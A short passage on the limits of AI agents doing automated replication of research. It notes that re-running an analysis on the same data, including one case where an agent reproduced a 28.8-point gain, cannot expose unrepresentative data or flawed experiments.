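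Automated replication is best at catching errors in code and reporting. Repeating an analysis on the same data won't reveal that the data are unrepresentative. A flawed experiment can also produce matching numbers, as it did when an agent reproduced the 28.8-point gain. Agents can write and run most of a re-test of a new scheduling rule or safety method, but someone still has to supply workloads or situations that the developers haven't used.
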